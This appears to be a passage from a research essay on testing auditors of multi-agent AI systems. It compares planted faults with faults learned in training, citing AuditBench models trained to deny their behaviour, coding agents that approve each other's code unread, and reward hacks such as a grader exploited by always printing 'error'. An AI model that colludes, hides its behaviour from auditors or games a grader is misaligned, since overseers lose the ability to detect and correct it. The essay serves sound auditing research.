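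*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers technical faults instead of collusion. Its benchmark contains 275 records from five multi-agent systems. The researchers injected ten types of fault while the systems were running. Matching runs without faults make it possible to count false alarms.

In each of these benchmarks, researchers plant faults by instructing agents to misbehave or by disturbing a system that already works. No published benchmark seems to test whether auditors can find a known fault that several agents learned together through training.

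### What a test of learned interaction would need

In the example of the two coding agents that approve each other's work without reading it, researchers might train 20 teams with a reward that favours quick approvals and 20 with a reward that depends only on whether the finished code works. To find out which teams are faulty, they would have to insert errors into the code and measure how many each team's reviewers catch, because some teams with the flawed reward might learn to review properly and some with the sound reward might become careless.

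The sound teams should include some that approve code quickly for a good reason, such as very short changes. Otherwise an auditor could score well by measuring review time alone. The researchers should also try an auditor that reads only one agent's record from each team. If it does as well as an auditor that reads both, the fault is visible in a single agent and the test does not measure what it should.

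Even 20 faulty teams would give only a rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate. If the auditor found 14 of them, the estimate would be 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Training 40 teams of language models would cost about $600,000, based on the average of about $15,000 for each of the two Diplomacy runs. Small networks in a simulated warehouse would cost far less, but testing on them would not measure how well an auditor reads conversations.

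### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for using them anyway, which is that other influences are hard to control when the misbehaviour is natural.

The way a fault is planted can affect the result as much as the auditor does. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then trained to imitate discreet answers, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the easier models would have recommended tools that fail on the harder ones.

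Planted faults may be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether a model's internal activity still looks natural after researchers plant a behaviour.

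Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find. The AuditBench models were trained to deny what they do, while the Diplomacy agents wrote duplicate diary entries openly. Most training bugs described so far involved no concealment. A low score on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would miss an ordinary reward hack.

Real failures can show where planted ones are unrealistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems without planted faults. Errors usually entered early, often before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. In most runs, the record contained evidence that agents could have used to stop the failure, but none did. A benchmark that inserts one obvious error late in a run would miss this pattern. But the collection includes only runs that people already knew had failed, so it cannot represent faults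 that earn a high reward and look like success.

A compromise is to plant the cause and let training produce the behaviour. General Reasoning could restore one of the flaws it repaired, such as the WebAssembly grader that rewarded programs for always printing "error", and train new teams in that environment. The researchers would know about the flaw, but the agents would still have to discover how to exploit it. This might take them as long as the hide-and-seek agents took to discover box surfing, or never happen, so someone would have to confirm that the agents had learned the exploit before scoring an auditor. The auditor would also need to be unfamiliar with the published account of the exploit.
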